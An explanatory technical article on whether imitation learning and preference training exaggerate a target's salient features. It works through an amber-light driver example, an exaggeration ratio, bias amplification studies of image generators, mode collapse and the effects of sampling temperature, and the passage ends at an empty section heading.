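# Does imitation learning exaggerate the most salient features of its target?

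## What it means to exaggerate a target

A system exaggerates its target when it learns the right tendency but shows too much of it. This can happen in imitation learning, where a system learns a behaviour by copying people or other systems that already show it. Engineers use imitation learning for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to write down as rules, such as driving and knot-tying. Exaggeration can also happen in a related family of methods, in which a system learns from people's choices between finished pieces of behaviour. Much of the manner of chat assistants comes from this kind of training.

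Suppose a driver stops for 30% of amber lights. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of her driving and let it drive the same roads, where it stops for 42%. The network is the learner, her driving is the target, and stopping at amber is a feature, which is any measurable property of behaviour. Whether the network has exaggerated her caution depends on how often other drivers stop. If they stop for 20% of amber lights, she is more cautious than most and the network is even more so, but if they stop for 60%, she is unusually bold and the network is less bold than she is.

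*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the learner's goal as matching the expert's distribution of features as closely as possible, under some chosen measure of difference. A learner that exaggerates misses this goal in a particular direction, by showing a feature more than the expert does. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, so a rate of 30% may be an average that matches no individual agent.

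### Demonstrations, preferences and sampling

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. Each recorded moment pairs what the driver saw with what she did. The network outputs a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every available action in a given situation, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write the quantity that training minimises as the average of −log π(a | h, g), where π is the policy, a the demonstrated action, h the history so far and g the task. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning and is applied to example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

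If all amber lights look alike to the network, that formula gives an average loss of 0.611 for a policy that stops with probability 0.30 and 0.642 for one that stops with probability 0.42. The loss is lowest when the policy stops exactly as often as the driver does. The training objective therefore does not by itself favour exaggeration, and an excess of 12 percentage points needs another explanation, such as too few recordings, situations that she never met, or the way the network's probabilities are turned into actions.

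Preference data are useful when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists ethical nuance and sensitivity to context as hard for developers to spell out in example answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it responds to questions at all. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. In the last stage, preference optimisation, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimisation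 (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons.

Lambert writes that fine-tuning on examples pushes the model towards specific next tokens, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. For this question, it matters more that demonstrations show how often something happens (she stopped 30% of the time), while preference data only show how responses compare. If raters pick the answer with a bulleted list in 55% of pairs, that doesn't determine how often lists should appear, so anyone who calls the assistant's lists excessive has to argue separately for what the right amount is.

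Both routes end in a policy, and some procedure must then pick an action from the policy's probabilities. The obvious procedure is to draw at random, so that an action with probability 0.30 occurs 30% of the time, but many systems do something else. If the network always takes the most likely action, a perfect copy of a driver who stops at amber 30% of the time never stops. A setting called temperature allows behaviour between these extremes, and values below 1 favour actions that are already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is in effect squared and the results rescaled, so the stopping rate falls from 30% to about 16%. At the same temperature, an action with probability 0.30 would rise to 56% if it had seven alternatives with probability 0.10 each. Gao and colleagues point to a robot-learning method, ACT, that trains with a hidden variable for alternative strategies but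 fixes this variable at its average during evaluation. Its success in evaluation is therefore no evidence that it can produce distinct strategies. An observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell whether a distortion comes from the policy or from the procedure that picks its actions.

### The exaggeration ratio

A single number can express how far the copy has overshot:

exaggeration ratio = (learner's rate − baseline rate) / (target's rate − baseline rate)

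The baseline is the rate in some comparison population, here other drivers on the same roads. If the baseline is 20%, the target 30% and the copy 42%, the ratio is 22 divided by 10, or 2.2, so the network departs from ordinary driving in the same direction as she does, but 2.2 times as far. A ratio of 1 means the copy is faithful, a ratio above 1 means it exaggerates, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means it understates. A negative ratio means the copy is on the opposite side of the baseline from the target. The formula also works for things the target does less often than the comparison population. If she had stopped for 10% of amber lights and the network for 4%, the ratio would be 1.6.

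The ratio depends on the baseline. If the figure for other drivers is 60%, the same pair of 30% and 42% gives a ratio of 0.6. A version of this problem arose in research on bias amplification in classifiers, the tendency of a trained model to magnify a bias already in its training data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that an influential earlier metric did not account for different base rates among the groups it compared, and that it did not distinguish between different kinds of amplification.

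The closest published relative of the ratio comes from research on stereotypes. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, compare where language models place American parties on survey scales with where the parties' own supporters place themselves. Their equation, which they take from Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, reads:

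believed mean = (1 + γ) × target group's mean − γ × contrast group's mean

Subtracting the contrast group's mean from both sides and dividing by the true difference between the groups gives an exaggeration ratio of 1 + γ. The network that stops for 42% of amber lights has a γ of 1.2. The equation shows that the ratio works for averages on a scale as well as rates, which matters for measuring caricature in models that imitate people.

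The ratio is unreliable when target and baseline nearly coincide. If other drivers stop for 29% of amber lights and she stops for 30%, a copy at 31% has a ratio of 2, a copy at 33% has a ratio of 4, and a copy at 28% has a ratio of −1. Differences this small can easily be noise. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a quotient has a singularity where its denominator is zero, so a noisy denominator close to zero makes the estimate unreliable. The proper confidence interval, given by Fieller's method, is then unbounded and may include every value. For the original example, with 1,000 amber lights observed for each of the three rates, the 95% Fieller interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.4, which is wide but clearly above 1. With 50 lights each, the ratio is still 2.2, but the interval has no upper limit and includes 1. Franz also warns that standard bootstrap intervals, which are computed by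 resampling the data, are always bounded, so they can miss their nominal confidence level by any amount when the denominator is near zero.

A sensible precaution is to report the gap between copy and target, 12 points here, alongside the ratio, because the gap has no denominator that could distort it. Bordalo and colleagues' model of human stereotyping predicts that beliefs distort reality most when the groups are similar. If something like this is true of learning systems, exaggeration would be strongest where the ratio is hardest to estimate.

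### Error, lost variety and habit

Some failures look like exaggeration but are a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which some people grasp the handle and others the rim. A network that averages the two movements reaches for a point in between and fails to grip the cup. No demonstrator ever does this, so the target rate and the baseline rate are both zero and the exaggeration ratio is undefined. A network can also make errors when the ratio is exactly 1. For example, it might stop for 30% of amber lights, the same share as its target, but at the wrong ones.

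Osa and colleagues describe the averaging as one of two things that can happen when a model is too simple for its data. They use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training minimises it in one direction, and a model that can represent only one strategy then averages over both. Minimising it in the reverse direction makes the model settle on one strategy, as with the second robot, which always takes the handle. That robot picks up cups perfectly well but has lost the variety of the people it learned from.

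Losing variety in this way is known as mode collapse, where outputs resemble one another more than samples from the target do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures it by taking the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide, and dividing the model's probability by the target's. A collision ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and one below 1 means that the model is more varied than its target, which the paper calls over-dispersion. The driver takes the same action at two amber lights with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Comparing several possible copies of her on both measures shows how little the two measures are related.

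| Copy stops for | Exaggeration ratio (baseline 20%, target 30%) | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 42% | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 1.41 |

The copy at 42% exaggerates her caution and is more varied than she is. The copy at 24% understates her caution and is less varied. The copy at 70% is exactly as varied as she is but has the two actions swapped, so it would score as perfect on a measure of diversity alone. Over-dispersion also occurs in practice. On a set of human solutions to programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues found collision ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 in four language models before any fine-tuning on that data.

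A model sometimes loses variety and exaggerates its target at the same time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when groups of raters disagree, standard preference learning can produce the majority's favourite far more often than the majority's share of the preferences warrants. Variety is lost because the minority's answers disappear, and the model exaggerates how far the raters' preferences depart from an even split.

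Exaggeration seems easiest to confuse with the learner's own habits. Researchers use "slop" for phrasing that appears orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists stock character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions as its usual forms. Suppose a model imitating a novelist who is fond of intensifiers uses twice as many as she does. It may have exaggerated her style, but it could equally use that many no matter whom it imitates.

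Training a second network in the same way on a driver who stops for 20% of amber lights can separate these explanations. If that network stops for 32%, both networks run 12 points high and preserve the 10-point difference between the drivers. The first network's ratio of 2.2 then reflects a general tendency to stop too often, unrelated to the driver it imitates. If the second network stops for 20%, the excess is specific to imitating the first driver, and exaggeration is the better description.

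### Three senses of "salient"

The claim that imitation exaggerates the most salient features of a target sounds intuitive, partly because "salient" can mean several things. It can mean conspicuous to observers. Lambert contrasts an early language model's advice on sleeping better, which is one plain sentence, with a modern answer to the same question that has headings, numbered steps and bullet points. Anyone can see the difference without reading either answer.

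Salient can also mean distinctive, or more frequent in the target than in a comparison group. Jeoung and colleagues express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of an attribute in the target group divided by its probability in the comparison group. Their example is red hair, which 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. The likelihood ratio is above 5, although 90% of people of Irish descent do not have red hair. A group's most distinctive attribute need not be its most common one, and according to Bordalo and colleagues, human stereotypes overweight distinctive attributes. A story generator that gave red hair to 30% of its Irish characters would have an exaggeration ratio of 3.5, with a baseline of 2%.

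The remaining sense concerns only how easily the learner picks up a feature. A feature is easy to pick up when it predicts the training data well enough and is simple for the network to detect. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence that ease matters. In controlled experiments, classifiers appeared to amplify bias mainly when an example's group was easier to recognise than its class. These experiments tested classification, so applying the result to the imitation of behaviour requires a further inference. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018), however, found that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can overestimate the importance of "weak" features, which are only moderately predictive, when training data are scarce. A classifier may therefore overuse various minor cues that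 nobody would pick out as important.

Red hair is both conspicuous and distinctive, which is probably why the senses of "salient" are so easy to confuse. Other features are salient in only one sense. An emergency stop is conspicuous, but it doesn't distinguish one driver from another. A driver who waits half a second longer than others before moving off at a green light has a distinctive habit that passengers may never notice. A driver's previous action is very easy for a network to pick up, since she is usually still doing what she was doing a moment before, but it is neither striking to an observer nor distinctive of her.

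The question about salient features is therefore three questions. The first is whether learners overproduce what people notice. Answering it requires evidence about what people notice, and casual reports are a poor guide because people would not complain about an equal excess of something inconspicuous. The second is whether learners overstate what sets a target apart, which requires comparison groups and baselines. The third is whether learners rely too heavily on what is easy to learn, which requires experiments that remove or alter the easy cue in training. A yes to the third question would not imply a yes to either of the others.

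## Choosing the target and measuring the gap

Measuring exaggeration requires choosing a target first, because a copy can match one record of a person's behavior and overshoot another. The driver who stops for 30% of amber lights on her commute might stop for 60% in lessons she records for learner drivers. A network that learns from the lessons and stops for 60% matches them exactly. But if other drivers stop for 20%, the network's exaggeration ratio measured against her commute is 4.

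### Teaching and ordinary behaviour

People behave differently when they demonstrate in order to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) analysed how 58 people steered across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Some colours lost them points, and every participant knew which. One group played for points. The researchers told the other group that a partner would watch the recording and apply its lessons to a new grid, and that the partner's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. These teachers returned to squares they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, against 0.10 for the players. Once they had reached a coloured tile, 87% of their visits were to coloured tiles, against 82% for the players. Both groups won about the same number of points, so a check on task performance would not have shown the difference.

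Ho and colleagues' model of teaching predicts which behaviours will grow. In the model, a teacher who wants to convey a reward function R (the rule that assigns points) picks a demonstration j with probability proportional to P(R | j)^α. P(R | j) is the probability that an observer would assign to R after watching j, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations.

In an invented example, two routes to a goal are equally good. People who are just heading there take the left route half the time, while people heading for a different goal take it 10% of the time. An observer with no prior opinion gives the first goal an 83% probability after seeing someone take the left route, and 36% after seeing someone take the right. A teacher with α = 1 therefore takes the left route 83 / (83 + 36), or 70%, of the time. With people heading for the other goal as the baseline, the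 demonstrations have an exaggeration ratio of 1.5 before any network has learned from them. The teacher exaggerates features that are salient in the sense of being distinctive.

How much this matters depends on the learner. Behaviour cloning would reproduce the doubling back, but a learner that works out the reward function and then plans its own route would not need to. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of recordings to a standard algorithm of the second kind, it recovered the true rewards better from the teaching. In a follow-up with human observers, *Communication in Action* (2020), Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that watching teaching rather than ordinary play multiplied the odds of judging a tile correctly by 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator meant to communicate multiplied the odds by 1.14. Developers should therefore record what instructions their demonstrators received.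 Example answers for chat assistants are probably closer to lessons than to ordinary writing, because their writers know that a model will learn from them.

Researchers usually compare a model trained on web data with either its training data or the real world. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that these comparisons measure different things. Comparing a model with its data shows whether training changed a proportion, while comparing it with real-world statistics shows how well the data and the model together reflect reality. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn that researchers have reported "amplification" from the second comparison alone, which cannot distinguish a model that exaggerates a stereotype from one that faithfully copies a stereotyped dataset.

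### What preference data can be compared with

Raters' judgments are the target of preference data. Suppose raters prefer the version with a bulleted list in 65% of comparisons. The figure might mean that lists win unanimously on 65% of questions and lose unanimously on the rest, in which case 65% is a sensible rate for lists on almost any view. It might also mean that 65 of every 100 raters prefer a list on every single question, and then the right rate depends on the norm:

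- Under a majority norm, every answer has a list, and 65% of raters get what they prefer.
- Under a proportional norm, 65% of answers have a list. Only 54.5% of raters then get what they prefer (0.65² + 0.35²), but the minority's favourite does not disappear.
- Under a personal norm, each user gets the format that he or she likes. Lists again appear in 65% of answers if users resemble the raters, but the system has to know who wants what.
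- Under a norm of practice, lists appear as often as competent people use them when they answer the same questions, which preference data cannot reveal.

An assistant that puts lists in 90% of its answers falls below the majority norm, exceeds the proportional norm, and may use lists far more often than people do. The majority norm is more defensible than its critics sometimes allow, because if everyone has to get the same format, the one most people prefer satisfies the most people.

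Developers can avoid this choice by comparing the reward model's judgments with the raters' judgments. They can set aside some of the raters' comparisons before training and then check what the model predicts for them. If raters chose the answer with a list in 65% of these pairs and the model's average predicted probability for that answer is 80%, the model has doubled the raters' departure from an even split. The check has to use predicted probabilities rather than the model's top choice, because a model that gave the list a 65% probability in every pair would pick it every time. Raters may also have chosen the answers with lists because they were more accurate, and only counterfactual pairs, which differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, can rule that out.

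### Matching the situations

A difference in circumstances can look like exaggeration. Suppose the driver stops for 20% of amber lights when she is close to the line and 60% when she is further back, and that she is close to the line at three quarters of her amber lights. Her overall rate is 30%. A network with the same habits that is close to the line at only 45% of its amber lights will stop for 42%. The entire 12-point gap comes from where the network was when the lights changed. Comparing the two rates within each kind of situation, then averaging the results using the driver's own mix of situations, removes this gap. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) uses a similar idea to measure playing style in video games, by sorting game states into discrete types.

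Seshadri and colleagues found a large effect of this sort in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used a classifier to label the people as male or female. For comparison, they drew 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned it. On average, the share of women was 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the generated images than in the training images.

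However, the captions differed from the prompts, which never mentioned gender. Of the sampled captions, 59.5% mentioned it explicitly, more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender in 68% of the examples with female mechanics and 30% of those with male mechanics. Women made up 25% of all the training images of engineers, 10% of those whose captions left gender out, and 10% of the images the model produced. With an even split as the baseline, the exaggeration ratio is 1.6 against all the training images and 1.0 against those whose captions left gender out. Some words could also mean something different in the captions than in the model's output. "President" in a caption often referred to the head of a company or an association, while the model drew heads of state.

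Seshadri and colleagues then closed the gap between captions and prompts in stages:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

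The figure of 0.68 understates the amplification, because a caption that says "female mechanic" largely determines the gender shown in the image. The 2.05 is a better estimate of the amplification that remains when the caption doesn't specify gender. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from a mismatch, but probably not all of it. The remainder also varied with the prompt's wording. With both restrictions in place, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

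A later study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), made a larger comparison without quite settling the question. It labelled nearly 200 million detected people in a public collection of captioned images. For more than 2,000 social categories, it compared the share of women in the data with the share in images from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a related collection. A straight line fitted to these pairs of shares explained about 64% of the variation in the model's output. This shows that the model largely follows the data, but it is weak evidence about exaggeration, because a model that doubled every departure from an even split would fit a straight line perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues also counted every caption that contained the category, including those that mention gender, so the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found could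 still be present.

Sampling settings also affect the measured gap. Roos and colleagues worked with image models trained on datasets whose proportions they knew, such as handwritten digits in which 90% of the examples of each digit have a matching background colour. The same trained model fell below the dataset's proportion with some settings and rose above it with others. Making the model follow the prompt more strongly increased the bias, and so did taking more steps to produce each image. For Stable Diffusion with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", changing only the number of steps moved the share of images with the stereotypical gender between 94.9% and 98.7%. Anyone reporting exaggeration should therefore state the settings and, ideally, use those that people use in practice.

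### Choosing features before looking

People rarely complain that a copy does something less often than its target, or that it overdoes something inconspicuous. A copy that overused and underused features equally often would therefore still draw complaints mostly about excess. Only a comparison across features, including inconspicuous ones, can show whether salience makes a difference.

Choosing features after looking at the results has a similar effect. If a copy has the right rate on each of 40 independent features, there is still an 87% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level. Choosing situations by their results can also mislead. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a method that searches for natural-sounding prompts with the highest possible bias score. This is a reasonable way to find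 faults, but the rates on those prompts can't be used to estimate the rates on ordinary ones.

A fair test would start from a fixed list of perhaps 40 features, drawn up before anybody looks at the copy. For the driver, the list might include emergency stops and use of the horn alongside the distance she leaves behind a parked car and the delay before she moves off. Each feature then needs three separate scores:

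1. For conspicuousness, people who have never seen the copy rate how noticeable the feature is in her driving.
2. For distinctiveness, the likelihood ratio compares her rate with that of other drivers.
3. For ease of learning, the experimenters count how many recordings a small network needs before it predicts the feature well.

A test of conspicuousness pairs each noticeable feature with an inconspicuous control that has a similar rate in her driving, a similar distance from the baseline, and similar scores for distinctiveness and ease of learning. Similar rates matter because a feature at 95% can rise by only 5 points. If the copy's rates exceed hers by 12 points for the noticeable features and 11 points for the controls, the copy is exaggerating both kinds and conspicuousness has little to do with it. The salience claim has real support if the controls show no excess while the noticeable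 features still do. With 20 such pairs the sample size is 20, even if each rate comes from thousands of recordings, because the claim is about features in general. Testing distinctiveness or ease of learning would need separate pairs, matched on the other scores.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) carried out part of this design in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained image generators that take no prompt, which ruled out any mismatch between prompts and captions. They measured all 40 attributes supplied with a set of celebrity faces and all 26 supplied with a set of clothes, using one classifier to label both the real and the generated images. For the faces, the average shift was as low as 0.71 points for attributes that are mostly either present or absent, such as eyeglasses and hats, but was always at least 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees,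 such as smiling or having a pointed nose.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to where the classifier's cut-off falls. If a trait follows a bell curve and the generator shifts the whole curve by a tenth of a standard deviation, the measured rate changes by 4 points when the cut-off is in the middle of the curve, but by only 0.6 when it is two standard deviations out. A quiet control should therefore also match its salient partner in how sharply the feature can be defined. Eyeglasses and hats are easy to notice and hardly shifted, which is weak evidence against a general salience effect, but smiling and heavy make-up are also easy to notice and were in the group that shifted more. The averages ignore direction, so they mix excess with shortage, and nobody rated how noticeable the attributes were. There still seems to be no direct test of salient features against matched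 quiet ones.

### The gap and its uncertainty

With the target, situations and features fixed, the arithmetic is short. Suppose the driver stops for 150 of 500 amber lights and the copy stops for 210 of 500 comparable ones. The rates are 30% and 42%, and the gap is 12 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error in it, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 500) = 0.030

or 3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 12 ± 5.9 points, or roughly 6 to 18. If the baseline of 20% also comes from 500 lights, the exaggeration ratio of 2.2 has a Fieller interval from about 1.5 to 4.3. The data leave little doubt that the copy stops too often, but they say much less about whether it overstates her caution by half or by a factor of four.

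Testing the copy and the driver in the same situations can narrow the interval considerably. If both face the same 500 lights, for instance in replayed recordings, and the copy stops at every light where the driver stopped plus another 60, the interval shrinks to about 3 points either way. The simple formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%, and Roos and colleagues instead use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact but often wider than necessary. By that method, a feature that never occurs in 500 cases could still have a true rate of up to 0.7%.

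The formula for the standard error assumes that the cases are independent, but they often aren't. If the 500 lights come from ten drives of 50 lights each, and two lights on the same drive have a correlation of just 0.05, the interval for the gap widens from 6 points either way to about 11. Prompts create the same problem. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, and the large differences between the prompts suggest that more prompts would have helped more than more images.

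Comparing the target with itself makes fewer assumptions. This means splitting the driver's recordings at random into two sets, computing the gap between them as if one set were the copy, and repeating this a thousand times. Each drive should stay whole, to preserve the correlation between neighbouring lights. With 500 independent lights in each set, 95% of these gaps would lie within 5.7 points of zero, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 12. With 50 lights in each set, the range is about 18 points either side of zero, and a gap of 12 is unremarkable. Keeping only the largest gap from each split can also correct for having looked at many features. With 40 independent features at rates near 30% and 500 lights in each set, the largest gap exceeds about 9 points in one split out of 20, so the gap for the copy's most exaggerated feature has to be larger than that to be unlikely by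 chance.

Zhang and colleagues did something similar with images. They compared random samples of 10,000 real faces with the full set of real faces held back from training, and found much smaller shifts than in 10,000 generated faces. If the target is a group, it also helps to compare individual members with the group's average. This measures how much people differ from one another rather than how much chance contributes. It is still useful because a copy 12 points above the average may be well within the range of real drivers.

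A classifier's labelling errors should also be compared with how much people disagree about the same labels. When Girrbach and colleagues checked their classifier's labels for perceived race and ethnicity, two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier (0.654 against 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Much of the classifier's apparent error was therefore disagreement that also exists between people. Labelling errors can shrink the measured gap without changing the ratio. If a detector misses 10% of real stops and wrongly reports a stop in 10% of the other cases, the measured rates become 26% for other drivers, 34% for the driver and 43.6% for the copy. The gap falls from 12 points to 9.6, but the ratio is still 2.2. The ratio is only preserved if the detector makes the same errors on all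 three, which is worth checking by hand on a sample from each, because a detector developed on human behaviour may make different errors on a machine's.

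## When training on demonstrations keeps proportions and when it shifts them

Behaviour cloning has no built-in tendency to exaggerate, and splitting its average loss into two parts shows why this is true of every feature:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the target's distribution of actions, q is the copy's, and H(p) is the target's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability that no copy can reduce. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If the driver stops for 30% of amber lights and the copy stops for 42%, the divergence is 0.031. Given unlimited recordings and a network flexible enough to represent the target, the best solution reproduces the target's rate for every feature, salient or not.

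### How far off a rate can be

If the divergence is low, it also follows that no rate is far off. By Pinsker's inequality, the copy's rate for any feature differs from the target's by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The actual gap can be close to this limit. For the copy that stops for 42% of amber lights, the limit is 12.4 points and the gap is 12.

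A limit of ten percentage points is loose for a rare habit. Suppose the driver sounds her horn at 1% of junctions. A copy that sounds it at 4.4% has a divergence of only 0.02, and if other drivers never use the horn there, its exaggeration ratio is 4.4. Developers usually can't compute the limit, because they observe the total loss and don't know how much of it is the target's entropy.

The guarantee disappears for long outputs, because a response's divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences. If each token contributes 0.02 on average, 100 tokens contribute 2, and the inequality allows a gap of 100 points, the largest possible. Skobelev and colleagues derive a similar bound on lost variety and note that it is uninformative for their own experiment with computer programs, which can run to hundreds of tokens. A low loss per token is therefore weak evidence that an assistant uses headings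 or bulleted lists at the right rate, and counting them in complete answers gives much better evidence.

### What small datasets do

Real training sets are limited, and Skobelev and colleagues worked out what this does to the collision ratio, where values above 1 mean lost variety. Imagine that engineers train many copies of the driver, each on its own small set of recordings. The average collision ratio of these copies is

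1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

where C(p) is the probability that the target does the same thing twice, 0.58 for the driver at amber lights. The variance measures how much the copies differ from one another. The bias is the difference between the copies' average probabilities and the target's. Neither the variance nor the squared bias can be negative, so both push towards mode collapse. The alignment term is twice the sum, over all actions, of the target's probability times the bias for that action. It is positive if the copies favour the target's common actions too much and negative if they favour its rare ones.

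Suppose half the copies stop for 20% of amber lights and half for 40%. Their average of 30% matches hers, so the bias and alignment are zero, and their average exaggeration ratio is 1. But the average probability of doing the same thing twice is 0.60 rather than 0.58, so the copies have lost a little variety because they differ from one another. If every copy stops for 42% instead, the squared bias adds 0.029 but the alignment term subtracts 0.096, because the copies overuse her rarer action. The collision ratio falls to 0.88. Limited data can therefore either increase or reduce variety.

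To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues invented two artificial languages with known true probabilities. For each language, they trained 100 small networks at each of 100 dataset sizes, or 20,000 networks in all. In one language, the networks started from random weights and were too varied with the least data and not varied enough over most of the remaining range. In the other, the networks had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. With only 500 training sequences, their average collision ratio was about 4.5, mainly because they differed so much from one another. The alignment term was positive only at intermediate dataset sizes, so starting with a preference for common tokens did not determine its sign. The two set-ups also differed in vocabulary and network size, so it is hard to say how much the starting point mattered.

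The remaining two experiments used human data and four small chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. One drew on the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. Skobelev and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the letters with the answers of real respondents in the same demographic group. The other experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were.

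| Model | General Social Survey, before fine-tuning | Highest at any amount of fine-tuning data | With all the data | CodeNet, before | CodeNet, with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

The figures are median collision ratios. The models started on both sides of 1, the human level, and roughly 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model's median within 10% of it on all three surveys. A small amount of data could make the match worse, however. Qwen3.5-2B started with almost exactly the human level of variety on the General Social Survey and lost more than half of it early in fine-tuning before recovering.

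The starting ratios for CodeNet are less reliable than those for the surveys. The comparison includes only programs that Python can parse, and just 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's programs parsed before fine-tuning, against 89.7% afterwards. The models also ran with different default settings, and Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning first by default. The ratios' movement towards 1 is more reliable than their starting values, because it held for all four models when each was compared on the same problems before and after fine-tuning.

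The collision ratio measures only spread, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to make two distributions equal. Before fine-tuning, the median distance was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey. Even Qwen3.5-2B, whose answers were about as varied as the human ones, put nearly a third or more of its probability on the wrong answers. Fine-tuning on all the data lowered the medians to between 0.06 and 0.11, so it brought the proportions of the answers, as well as their spread, closer to the human ones.

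Some of the respondents in that comparison had also supplied training data. Against respondents the models had not seen, the final distances were between 0.19 and 0.28. Some of these groups had only five answers to a question, though, so even a perfect copy would score badly. If a group splits evenly between two answers, a random sample of five people is on average 0.19 away from the true proportions. More importantly, the models had trained on the same questions, so the results don't show that a model will have the right proportions on new questions.

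### Taking the likeliest option

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which can distort the proportions of even a perfect copy unless T is 1. Suppose a driver takes the motorway for 70% of her trips and back roads for 30%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.49 and 0.09, so after rescaling, a perfect copy takes the motorway for about 84% of trips and back roads for 16%. If the copy always takes the most likely option, the split is 100 to 0. Against a baseline of drivers who use both routes equally, the exaggeration ratios are 1.7 and 2.5.

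A low temperature exaggerates whatever is most common in a given situation, so a distinctive feature survives only if it is also the most common choice. At a temperature of 0.5, the copy of the amber-light driver stops 16% of the time, while other drivers stop 20% of the time. An accurate record of an unusually cautious driver therefore produces a copy that is bolder than average. Similarly, a story generator that always picked the most likely hair colour would never give an Irish character red hair.

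Overall rates can hide the distortion. The driver who stops 30% of the time might stop 20% of the time when she is close to the line and 60% of the time at the quarter of lights where she is further back. A copy that always takes the most likely action never stops when close and always stops when further back, so it stops 25% of the time overall. That is only 5 points below the driver's rate, although the copy is off by 20 points in one situation and 40 in the other. The distortion would vanish if the network's inputs included whatever determined when the driver stopped, because its probabilities would then all be close to 0 or 1.

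Engineers have good reasons to take the most likely option anyway. A copy that always chooses the motorway predicts the driver's route correctly on 70% of trips, while one that chooses at random in her own proportions is correct on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). The most likely option can also be better than what most people do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most likely move, both networks played at a rating of about 1500. The researchers explain that a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players, which removes mistakes that only a minority would make. The networks therefore play better by copying the players less faithfully. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, so the vote doesn't always help.

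### Amplified associations in image labels

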